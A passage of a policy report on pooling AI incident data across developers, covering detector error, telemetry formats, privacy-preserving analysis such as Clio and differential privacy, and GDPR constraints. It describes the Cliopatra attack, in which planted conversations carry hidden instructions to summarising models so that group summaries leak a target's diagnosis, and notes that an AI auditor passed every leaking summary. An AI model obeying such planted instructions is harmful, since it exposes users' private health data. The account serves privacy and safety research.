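Automated traffic can also inflate the denominator of incident rates. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, has large spikes late in its record. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces them to large numbers of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, and limits its main analysis to conversations from before September 2024. A developer that counted such traffic as ordinary sessions would suddenly seem safer even if its model hadn't changed.

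Rates of flagged content depend on the users as well as the detector. *WildChat* (2024) applied OpenAI's moderation tool to several datasets. The tool flagged 5.93% of WildChat as sexual, against 0.08% of ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users chose to share. Both datasets consist largely of conversations with ChatGPT, so most of this roughly seventyfold gap probably comes from who was using it and what they were willing to publish. The two figures would therefore be misleading as safety scores for two products.

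### Two detectors, one failure rate

The detectors themselves can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two developers have identical products and users and agree on every definition. Each handles a million sessions, and each has 1,000 real failures. Neither can read a million sessions, so both use AI classifiers to flag the failures. The reported rate is then

r = s × p + f × (1 − p)

where p is the true failure rate, s is the classifier's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and f is the share of uneventful sessions it flags by mistake. With invented values for s and f, the results look like this.

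| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures per million sessions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 45% |
| Uneventful sessions flagged by mistake | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Real failures flagged | 900 | 450 |
| False alarms | 999 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 1,899 | 550 |
| Total after people check every flag | 900 | 450 |

Judging by the raw totals, A looks about three and a half times as dangerous as B. But more than half of A's flags are false alarms, because even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes among 999,000 uneventful sessions. People can check the 1,899 flags and discard the false ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that because flagged cases of rare events in agent logs are easy to check, analysts should worry more about the cases the search missed. After the check, A still reports twice as many failures as B, only because A has the better detector.

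A steward could correct for this by running both classifiers on the same test transcripts. If these contained 200 known failures, B's classifier would catch about 90, which implies a sensitivity of 45% and a true total of 450 ÷ 0.45 = 1,000. With only 200 test cases, the estimated sensitivity could easily vary by chance from about 38% to 52%, which would move the corrected total between about 870 and 1,180. The correction also assumes that real failures are as easy to spot as those in the test, which is doubtful for new kinds of failure.

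Not knowing how much a detection tool misses is also a practical problem. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), which describes a collection of a million conversations, reports that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5% of them. According to the paper, the true share is probably higher because the tool may miss a lot.

Sometimes no detector is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports an 11-month gap in Anthropic's coverage, during which the classifiers could not have flagged any of those chats. A pool that recorded only the number of alarms and the number of exchanges would have counted all 133 million exchanges as safe. Every count therefore needs to come with the detector's version, its score on a common test and the share of traffic it covered.

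### Two datasets that cross company lines

Despite these obstacles, two projects have studied use across many providers. OpenRouter, which acts as a reseller, logs requests to more than 300 models in one format. Aubakirova and colleagues, who work for OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed records of billions of requests, totalling more than 100 trillion tokens. The records included each request's time, model, provider, token counts and speed, and whether it used tools, but the researchers never had access to the text.

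The study's data on what people used the models for came from labels that OpenRouter had produced for about 0.25% of prompts. Customers had agreed to the labelling in exchange for a discount. The labelling tool, a Google service, read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and an agent's standing instructions may take up all of those. The study's "roleplay" category included everything the tool classed as adult content. Location came from billing details, so a multinational's use in many countries might all be counted under one country.

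The study describes OpenRouter as giving a representative view of how people use language models. That seems overstated, since the data leave out people who go directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The more serious limit for a pool is that the records show that a request took place but not whether it led to harm, so they could supply the denominator of a failure rate but not the numerator. Still, using one intermediary's logs avoids many disputes over definitions, which is a good reason to invite such companies to join.

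The AI Observatory, which researchers from Stanford, MIT and other institutions presented in August 2026, does include the text of conversations. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it combines 24,521 conversations from seven earlier datasets, collected with users' consent. They contain 85,633 exchanges between some 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, told Guo that there was no independent source to corroborate the companies' reports.

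Filtering such a collection can change any rate calculated from it. If one analyst used all the conversations and another kept only the half that were about work, their denominators would differ by a factor of two before either had looked for a failure.

The Observatory's collection averages about 470 conversations per model, far too few to measure rare failures. By the rule of three, a model with no failures in 470 conversations could still be failing in one of every 160. Consent may also skew the sample. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, which describes a pilot that let three outside institutions study Claude usage data, argues that public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic has an interest in that argument, but the companies' own reports do not resolve the question either. In introducing its own series of usage data, OpenAI acknowledges a lack of consistent, comparable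 information about how people use AI tools in the economy.

### A minimum common record

A pool could start by asking for only seven fields instead of a full agent trace. Those fields would be enough to calculate a failure rate and judge whether it was comparable with another company's. The closest thing to a shared format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common names for the records software produces. The table compares the seven fields with those listed in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* and its companion document on model calls, using the chair order as an example.

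| Field | Entry for the chair order | What OpenTelemetry supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Event type | Agent bought the wrong quantity | Codes for technical errors and results of evaluations; no common list of harmful actions |
| Severity | Money at risk, order reversible | No dedicated field |
| Model version | The model that replied, and the assistant's own version | Fields for both |
| Deployment type | Business application, through a reseller | No dedicated field |
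| Tools and permissions | Ordering system; could buy without approval | Tool names, descriptions and calls; no dedicated field for permissions |
| Denominator | One of 52,000 sessions that week | Conversation identifiers and token counts, from which a company could calculate totals |
| Detection method | Customer complaint | An evaluation's name, score and explanation; no dedicated fields for its sensitivity or coverage |

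Severity is the most damaging omission. Kirgis and colleagues point out that under pass-or-fail scoring, a coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same score as one that deletes an entire branch of a code repository. Without a severity field, pooled records from across the industry would also fail to distinguish minor errors from serious ones.

Companies may also leave the existing fields empty. The only fields that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires for every call to a model are the type of operation and the provider's name. It recommends recording which model generated the reply but doesn't require it. Prompts, replies and tool definitions are optional, and the document warns that prompts and replies are likely to contain sensitive information. Even the provider's name can be wrong, because software that reaches a model through an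 intermediary may be unable to identify who is running it.

Companies often store only a sample of their traces, which can distort failure rates. If an application kept every failed session but only one in 100 of the others, a simple count of the stored sessions would exaggerate a low failure rate almost a hundredfold. To calculate the rate correctly, analysts need either the total number of sessions or a record of the sampling rate.

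The software company, the reseller and the developer might each report the chair order, so one mistake would be counted three times. A steward could merge the duplicates using one of OpenTelemetry's recommended fields, an identifier for each model reply, provided that all three companies had kept the same identifier.

The OpenTelemetry format is still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, say that different agent frameworks produce logs too varied to combine easily. They sell a product meant to solve this problem, but researchers without a commercial interest have run into it too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a collection of publicly shared chats from five services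 and had to leave Claude out of its cross-platform comparison because the records did not fit the common format. That excluded only 911 of 129,584 conversations, but in a pool the same incompatibility would exclude a whole developer.

Companies' software can already record model versions, tool calls and session totals, so companies mostly need to turn on that recording and standardise it. Event types and severities will take longer, because people have to agree on them. A pool could begin with events that users reverse, such as an order that a customer cancels within the hour or a deleted file that someone restores. The application's log shows these reversals, so no classifier has to read the conversation. Analysts would still need to check a sample, because some users will only have changed their minds.

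## How conversations could be analysed without being exposed

A pool can count cancelled orders without anyone reading a conversation. But finding out why an agent ordered 400 chairs usually means reading one, and the text may include the customer's address, its prices or a complaint about a colleague. A pool could handle such text in four ways, which differ mainly in where the conversations stay and who can read them.

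| Design | Where the conversations stay | What the steward receives | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central store of de-identified records | With the steward | Transcripts without names and other identifying details | The steward's analysts |
| Federated queries | With each company | Counts and other summaries | Each company's authorised staff |
| Locked computing environment | On protected hardware, encrypted | The output of approved programs | Nobody, if the hardware works |
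| AI-generated summaries of groups | With each company | The title, description and size of each group | An AI model and the company's authorised staff |

### A central store

A central store is the design closest to ASIAS. Each company would delete names, addresses and account numbers from its transcripts and send the rest to the steward. Analysts would have more freedom than under any other design, because they could read whole sessions, follow unexpected leads and link one company's records to another's.

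Of the telemetry developers could pool, conversation text exposes users the most, because people describe themselves as they type. An altitude reading reveals little about a pilot once the tail number is removed, but a user who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a job may be recognisable without a name. Software that removes personal details also misses some. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had small AI models summarise 100 invented medical chats with instructions to omit identifying information. The summaries by Claude Haiku 3 still revealed the patient's gender in 53% of cases, the disease in 49% and the age in 22%, and full transcripts would reveal more. The instructions mentioned names and locations but not illnesses, so the result partly reflects a disagreement about what counts as identifying.

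A steward cannot take back text once copies have spread. Annamalai and colleagues note that several sensitive conversations have disappeared from the public WildChat collection, but anyone who downloaded it earlier may still have them.

Another option is to rely on consent, as Anthropic did in December 2025 when it published transcripts of AI-led interviews with 1,250 professionals, although Li (2026) points out that it did not disclose the full consent process. People who agree to an interview at least know that somebody will study it, but an office manager ordering chairs through an AI system doesn't expect that. Whether the edited text would still count as personal data is a legal question.

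### Sending the question to the data

At first, ASIAS left the data on the airlines' own servers. Sentinel, the network that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses to monitor the safety of medicines, still works this way. Health insurers and hospital systems keep their own patient records but convert them to a common format. A coordinating centre sends them all the same program. Each organisation runs it on its own computers, checks the result and returns a summary, usually a set of counts. The centre adds up the summaries without receiving the patients' files.

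The case of dabigatran, a blood thinner, shows why this is useful. After the drug went on sale in the United States in 2010, the FDA soon received many reports of serious bleeding. Warfarin, the older drug it was replacing, also causes bleeding, and the reports did not include how many people were taking each drug, so the FDA could not tell from them which was worse. Sentinel's pilot version quickly supplied those numbers, and in 2012 the FDA used it to compare bleeding rates among new users of the two drugs. Dabigatran's rate did not appear to be higher, but the comparison did not adjust for differences between the patients. A larger and more careful FDA study in 2014 found that dabigatran caused more bleeding in the gut than warfarin but less in the brain.

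An AI steward could likewise ask every developer how many supposedly offline test machines had contacted public internet addresses, and out of how many runs. The answers would contain no text. But they would depend on each company running the program honestly on complete logs, and on a common format that AI companies do not yet have. The steward also could not link a credential stolen at one company to its use at another.

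Even plain counts can expose someone. Suppose one query counts 101 users who discussed a certain illness, and the same query with one small town left out counts 100. Anyone who sees both results learns that exactly one user in that town discussed the illness.

### Approved code in a locked environment

A trusted execution environment is part of a computer whose hardware keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. Google uses these environments to study activity on people's phones. InfoQ (2025) describes a version that finds frequently typed words. Each phone encrypts its data before uploading it, and only programs approved in advance can decrypt it. These programs add random noise to their results. A public log records the software and cryptographic proofs so that outsiders can check what ran.

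*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) applies the technique to generative AI features on devices. Free text is hard to count, so an AI model inside the environment interprets it first (Tandon, 2026, *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*). The system then combines the model's answers across users. The totals leave the environment only if they meet set conditions for anonymity, according to slides published by USENIX.

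In a pool, approved code could compare several companies' records without any person reading them. It could find the same stolen credential at two developers, or detect that three companies had reported the same chair order.

The hardware is one weak point, since researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from chips of this kind. The approval process is another, because a locked environment guarantees which program ran but does not stop an approved program from printing unusual sentences from the conversations. Analysts also cannot read a strange conversation to check whether the AI model misread it.

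### How Clio summarises groups

Federated queries are best for questions that analysts already know to ask. Anthropic built Clio to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for. It introduced the system in December 2024 and, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

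1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts such as the number of turns.
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts them into groups.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
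4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Claude checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
6. Claude arranges the groups into a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

The paper estimates that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so cost is unlikely to stop a pool from using the method.

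To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, against 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects it was right 84% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for a safety pool. The paper attributes some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material and some to overlapping categories. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% accurate.

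The privacy test used an AI auditor to look for details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. It found them in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The auditor had scored 98% on a separate set of 1,237 examples. But Clio's own last check also uses an AI auditor, so a kind of detail that such auditors miss could get past both checks.

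### Three outside groups use it

In 2026 Anthropic let three research groups design their own studies with the tool. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the details.

| Group | Subject | Data, April–May 2026 | Categories altered or removed | Conversations affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and Language Technologies Lab, Stanford | How people divide work with AI | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
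| Human Information Processing Lab, Oxford | How people feel while using Claude | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | How much time coding agents save | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The partnerships began in February. The researchers wrote their own questions and tested them on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final versions, and the company then ran them on its own servers. The researchers received descriptions and counts but never saw a Claude user's conversation. All the data came from consumer plans.

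The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the groups could publish what they liked. They had about 60 days to analyse the results, and Anthropic published its account in August. Anthropic found the process slow and labour-intensive, and a pool that took half a year to produce results would be of little use against a fast-moving fault.

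Anthropic's staff checked every open-ended category before releasing it. They released most of the categories that described misuse, but redacted or removed those that showed how users had got around Claude's safeguards. That is reasonable for public results, but other developers in a safety pool would need these findings most, since the same methods may work on their models. A pool would therefore need a restricted channel for sharing them.

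The wording of questions caused a different kind of error. Claude must answer each question for every conversation, so if a question asks for a criticism, Claude will supply one even when nothing went wrong. It also tends to use harsh labels, and may describe agreeing with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Some questions worked well on WildChat but gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and nobody could read the conversations to find out why. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model. The percentages for Oxford in the table exclude that question.

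The appendix warns that the published accuracy figures apply to conversation topics, not to judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' feelings. It also advises against using the open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is. A pool could instead use those groups to find kinds of failure, then count each kind with a separate classifier that can return "nothing notable".

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London. The auditors had two weeks, the group descriptions, Anthropic's list of the privacy risks it meant to prevent, and $1,000 in Claude credits with an offer of more. They could not identify any user, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy violation but plans to raise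 its minimum group sizes substantially.

### Planting conversations

The audit did not test an attacker who plants conversations before a study begins. Annamalai and colleagues designed such an attack, called Cliopatra, and tried it on their own copy of Clio. Suppose the attacker knows a man's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn his diagnosis. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention those details and contain hidden instructions for the models that write the summaries. If the system groups the man's conversation with these 49, the group meets the minimum and the instructions make the summary name his disease. Otherwise, the system discards the group.

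With Claude models, 1,000 ordinary chats and one known symptom, the basic attack recovered the disease in 34% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known details alone. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a summary clearly matched, got an answer in 17% of cases and was right every time. The attack weakened as the dataset grew. With 100,000 chats, it worked on only 2% of targets even with five known symptoms, though its answers were still always right.

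Across four families of models, the attack produced 163 summaries from which the disease could be read with confidence. Clio's last check, an AI auditor, rejected none of them. It gave more than half of them its top privacy score, often on the grounds that they contained no names.

Anthropic considers planting conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the trouble. Outsiders learn the dates of a study only afterwards, and any conversations they planted would have to be selected by random sampling. If a study took one conversation in 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of being selected. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that malicious actors already send AI services very large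 numbers of conversations.

Anthropic's argument seems fairly strong for an occasional study of a small sample. It is weaker for a safety pool, which would have to search all sessions to find rare failures. The pool would probably also repeat the same queries on a schedule known to staff at several companies. Annamalai and colleagues also see possible weaknesses in the systems that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google use to study conversations, though they have not tried to exploit them.

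### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a result can reveal about any one record, however many conversations an attacker plants. An analysis M meets the standard if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter is ε, and smaller values give stronger protection. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure, which may be zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a result that had a 1% chance of appearing without your record could have at most a 2.7% chance with it, because e^ε is about 2.7. Anyone who saw the result would learn little about whether your record was included.

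Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a system like Clio. Urania adds noise when it forms groups of conversations and again when it measures their sizes, and it skips groups whose noisy size is too small. An AI model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and writes each group's description from the most common keywords alone, so an instruction planted in a conversation can't make it copy somebody's text into the description.

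Urania's formal privacy guarantee makes its output less detailed. Liu and colleagues checked how many of the topics found by a version of Clio without formal guarantees also appeared in Urania's output. The share was 72% at the weakest privacy setting they tested and 8% at the strongest, where the number of groups had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so someone who discussed the same illness in 20 chats would get less protection than the stated ε suggests.

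When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time at ε = 25 with Claude models, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, they were right 65% of the time. The noise helped in practice even though neither setting gives a meaningful mathematical guarantee of privacy, since e^25 is already about 72 billion.

Much stronger privacy settings are workable when the subject is common enough. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04, and still found roughly 800 groups, including one for pictures of people crying with celebrities in convenience stores at night. Random sampling probably helped, because any given conversation was unlikely to be included. But the noise prevented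 precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories. The study also dropped every group with fewer than 50 conversations, so the same method may miss rare incidents, such as six deleted folders.

*SHIP* (2026), which compares five methods with strict guarantees, notes that earlier research mostly handles one attribute at a time. This is a further problem because a safety analyst would often want to combine several, for example to break down failures by model version, tool and type of deployment.

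### Six developers, with noise

Counts of known failures need less noise than descriptions do. The six developers in the example together expect six failures in an ordinary week. If each user can change a count by at most one, adding Laplace noise with scale 1/ε meets the standard. This noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1.

If the developers don't trust the steward with their exact counts, each must add its own noise before sending anything. The variances add up, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √(6 × 2) ≈ 3.5, which is larger than the count's own random variation of √6 ≈ 2.4. Adding noise only once, to the total, would keep the noise's standard deviation at 1.4. The table shows how this noise affects the chance of noticing within a week that the failure rate has doubled everywhere, with false alarms still limited to 1% of ordinary weeks.

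| Noise | Standard deviation of the noise | Alarm at | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13 | 42% |
| Added once, to the total | 1.4 | 13.2 | 36% |
| Added separately by each developer | 3.5 | 16.3 | 18% |

When each developer adds noise separately, the pool does worse than six developers who watch their own exact counts and warn each other. That alternative works 28% of the time, though with more false alarms. The choice of how noise is added could therefore determine whether pooling counts is worthwhile.

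Secure aggregation lets the developers add noise only once without showing anyone their exact counts. Each pair of developers agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts. Suppose developer A has two failures, developer B has one, and their secret number is 812. A sends 814 and B sends −811. The two figures add up to three, but neither reveals a count. With six developers there are 15 pairs, and all the secret numbers cancel in the total. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so each masked figure looks completely random.

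Before masking its count, each developer also adds a small share of the noise. The shares follow a distribution chosen so that six of them add up to a single draw of Laplace noise. One share would protect a developer's count poorly, but nobody sees that count without its mask. The scheme fails if five developers collude with the steward, because they can subtract their own counts and shares from the total and see the sixth developer's count with very little noise. The scheme also hides which developer's failures have risen and would hide whether a developer had submitted a false count.

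The privacy guarantee weakens each time the same person is counted. If one person could appear in all 52 weekly totals, a weekly ε of 1 would add up to 52 over the year, which is too high to give meaningful protection. Counting only each user's first failure of the year would keep the annual figure at 1, but the totals would not show when the same fault affected someone repeatedly. Someone who used two of the developers' products could still be counted twice.

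### Minimum group sizes and rare failures

Many published systems also withhold results for small groups. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that researchers on the large ChatGPT study ran approved queries in a secure environment that returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. The rule is easy to explain and hides most individuals.

A minimum number of users would also exclude much of what a safety pool is meant to find. If every failure affects a different user, a single developer with one failure a week would need almost a year to reach a minimum of 50. Six such developers together would need more than eight weeks, and a minimum of 100 would double both times. Pooling shortens the wait only if the minimum applies to the combined total, which requires secure aggregation, a locked environment or a trusted steward. Tamkin and colleagues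 acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Minimum group sizes do not always protect people either. An attacker can fill a group with planted accounts, as Cliopatra does, and a reader can sometimes work out a hidden number by elimination. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the report omits that figure.

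For failures that a pool has already defined, noisy counts work better than a minimum size. A weekly total of six, give or take one or two, is useful to analysts and reveals little about any user. Noisy counts work less well when the list of failure types is long. Among 1,000 types that never occurred, noise at ε = 1 would make three or four appear to have occurred at least five times. New kinds of failure are harder still, because somebody has to read a case before anyone can define what to count.

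### Returning a case to the company that holds it

That reader could work for the company that already has the conversation, as in Anthropic's own investigations. When Anthropic runs Clio for safety, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. They found a network of automated accounts that was using Claude to produce search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke the rules. Staff review such cases themselves, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on Clio's groups.

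In a pool, the steward could send every contributor the same query. Each contributor's authorised staff would read any matching sessions, which would stay on its own systems, and return a short coded report giving the type of event, its severity, the model version and whether the cause might lie in software that others use. If two reports looked alike, the steward could ask all the contributors to run a narrower query. The steward might learn that purchasing agents at two companies had ordered ten times too much, without learning which customers were involved. Dates and sectors would have to be vague, since a report of an unusual bank transfer on a particular day could identify the bank.

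This leaves each company to judge its own failures. A company may miss the significance of its records, as OpenAI did, or prefer not to recognise an embarrassing case. A pool could set deadlines, require a written reason for every dismissal and let an outside reviewer read a random sample of dismissed cases on the company's premises.

The partnership would also need to limit how many conversations people read. When Anthropic searched its test transcripts, the first pass flagged millions, far too many for staff to check. Some flagged users will have done nothing wrong. Using Clio, Anthropic found that its safety classifiers had been flagging job seekers who wanted help with their CVs.

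Contributors should agree beforehand on what may happen to a user whose session turns up in this way. The airlines' rule against punishment suits someone whose agent deleted the wrong folder better than someone running thousands of fake accounts.

The procedure also has to be fast. Under a 30-day retention limit, a developer would have deleted its earliest unflagged cases long before six developers together reached the minimum group of 50 cases. Each query should therefore require developers to preserve matching sessions immediately, before anyone decides whether they matter.

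## Privacy and data-protection law for user conversations

A company needs a legal ground before it preserves a session for a pool or shares any part of it. The legal requirements depend largely on whether the session still counts as information about a person after software has removed the names, and it usually does.

In 2006 AOL published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches about her town and about people with her surname. AI has since made this kind of identification easier. When Li tested 24 of Anthropic's published interviews with scientists, widely available AI models with web search linked six of the interviews to particular scientific works.

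A conversation may also identify people who took no part in it. Someone who pastes in a sister's email and asks for help with the reply gives the developer the sister's words, and perhaps details of her divorce. An agent with access to an inbox may quickly read hundreds of such emails. The user can agree to share the session but cannot consent for the sister.

### One transfer under the GDPR

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Suppose the office that received 400 chairs was in Lyon, and the model's developer wants to send the session to a steward in the United States.

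The office manager's employer is probably the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the personal data in the session. The software company is a processor, which handles the data on the employer's instructions, and the reseller and the developer are further processors down the chain. A processor that sends the session to a pool for its own reasons goes beyond its instructions, so it becomes a controller itself, must justify the transfer and has probably broken its contract. The developer of a consumer chatbot is normally the controller from the start.

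A steward that only ran analyses its contributors had ordered could be a processor. If it chose what to investigate, it would be a controller. If a board of contributors approved the studies, the contributors and the steward might all be joint controllers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018, in a case about Facebook pages, that a joint controller does not need to have access to the data. A developer could therefore share responsibility for records of a rival's users without having access to those records.

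The next step is to compare the new use with the original purpose. The GDPR lists several factors for this comparison, including how closely the two purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and the possible consequences for the people concerned. A customer who complains about a wrong order would expect the software company to look into it, but probably not an industry body on another continent.

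The GDPR presumes that reusing data for research or statistics is compatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position on reforming the GDPR, describes research as independent work that adds to society's general knowledge. It suggests that researchers might show transparency by publishing their results. A pool that shared its findings only with its contributors would fit that description poorly. The statistics category may fit better, but the GDPR's recitals rule out using statistical results for decisions about a particular person, such as closing an account.

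The transfer also needs its own legal basis. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities, but that duty does not cover contributions to a voluntary pool. A company must therefore rely on consent or "legitimate interests". To rely on legitimate interests, it must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Preventing AI failures is a strong interest, but need is harder to show, because the company does not need to send a transcript if a count would answer the question.

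The Council's June draft would help somewhat with the balancing. It says companies may process personal data for AI under legitimate interests where appropriate, and it counts accurate and safe outputs as a possible benefit to society. Its safeguards include an unconditional right to object.

Sensitive data is the largest obstacle. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions, sex life or certain other matters, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed set of data that it cannot separate, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. A conversation in which an office manager mentions needing a special chair for a bad back contains such an item.

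To process sensitive data, a pool could rely on explicit consent or on an EU or national law that permits the use of such data in research. If an office manager mentions their own back problem and a colleague's, the manager's consent would cover only the manager's information. The proposed reform would create an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI development and operation, but the June draft excludes data that people provide to an AI system in use, which makes up most of a conversation log.

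Data minimisation, the rule that companies should use no more personal data than a purpose requires, also limits what the steward may receive. To study the chair order, analysts would need the quantity requested, the quantity ordered, the call to the ordering system and the model version, but not the delivery address. ASIAS often collects routine records first and looks for hazards afterwards, which conflicts with this rule. Sending queries to run on each company's own logs makes it easier to comply.

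Finally, any transfer of the data from the EU to the US must comply with EU law. The EU recognises US protection as adequate only for organisations certified under the Data Privacy Framework. To qualify, an organisation must come under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the US transport department, which generally excludes non-profits. A non-profit steward like MITRE would therefore probably need standard contractual clauses approved by the European Commission, plus an assessment of whether US law undermines them. These requirements would still apply if the records stayed in the EU and people in the US read them remotely, since EU regulators treat remote access as a transfer. The steward could avoid them by having a European partner analyse the records and send only anonymous totals to the US.

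### Coded comments about a failed bank

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a steward would prefer to receive records that count as anonymous when the steward holds them. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice clarified when records meet that condition. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, and the Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU body that deals with failing banks.

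The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerns a dispute that followed the 2017 resolution of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, when the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors. The SRB collected comments from them and replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to people, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. It then shared coded data with a contractor, Deloitte. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data* notes that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte would receive the data.

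The EU Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. According to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, that depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The same comment could be personal data at the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which had the key to the codes, and anonymous at Deloitte.

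The SRB still lost on two points that matter for a pool. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court held that the comments, as personal opinions, related to the people who wrote them. It also held that the duty to inform people of their data's recipients must be assessed from the controller's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters at that point, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

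The case arose under the privacy rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses identical definitions. Before collecting conversations for the pool, a developer would therefore need to tell users about the steward, or at least the kind of body that would receive their data. It would have to send a new notice before using conversations it had already collected.

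A steward also probably could not claim to know as little as Deloitte did about whose data it held. The comments Deloitte received answered an official consultation on one subject, whereas an AI conversation can cover any part of a user's life. A steward would also combine records from several companies, which would give it more ways to identify someone. The court treats identification as unlikely if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. AI models that can search the web have reduced all three. A contract forbidding the steward to identify anyone would help, but less than a legal prohibition would.

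### Rewriting the definition of personal data

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would amend the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that had no means it was reasonably likely to use to identify the person. If that organisation passed the information to someone who did have such means, it would become personal data only for the recipient.

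Suppose a steward receives coded excerpts from six developers and circulates one among them. The developer that supplied the excerpt still has the original conversation and can match the two. Under the Commission's wording, the GDPR would apply to that developer but not to the steward. Under the Council's June draft, the steward would also have to comply, because passing data to someone who can identify the person makes it personal data for the sender too.

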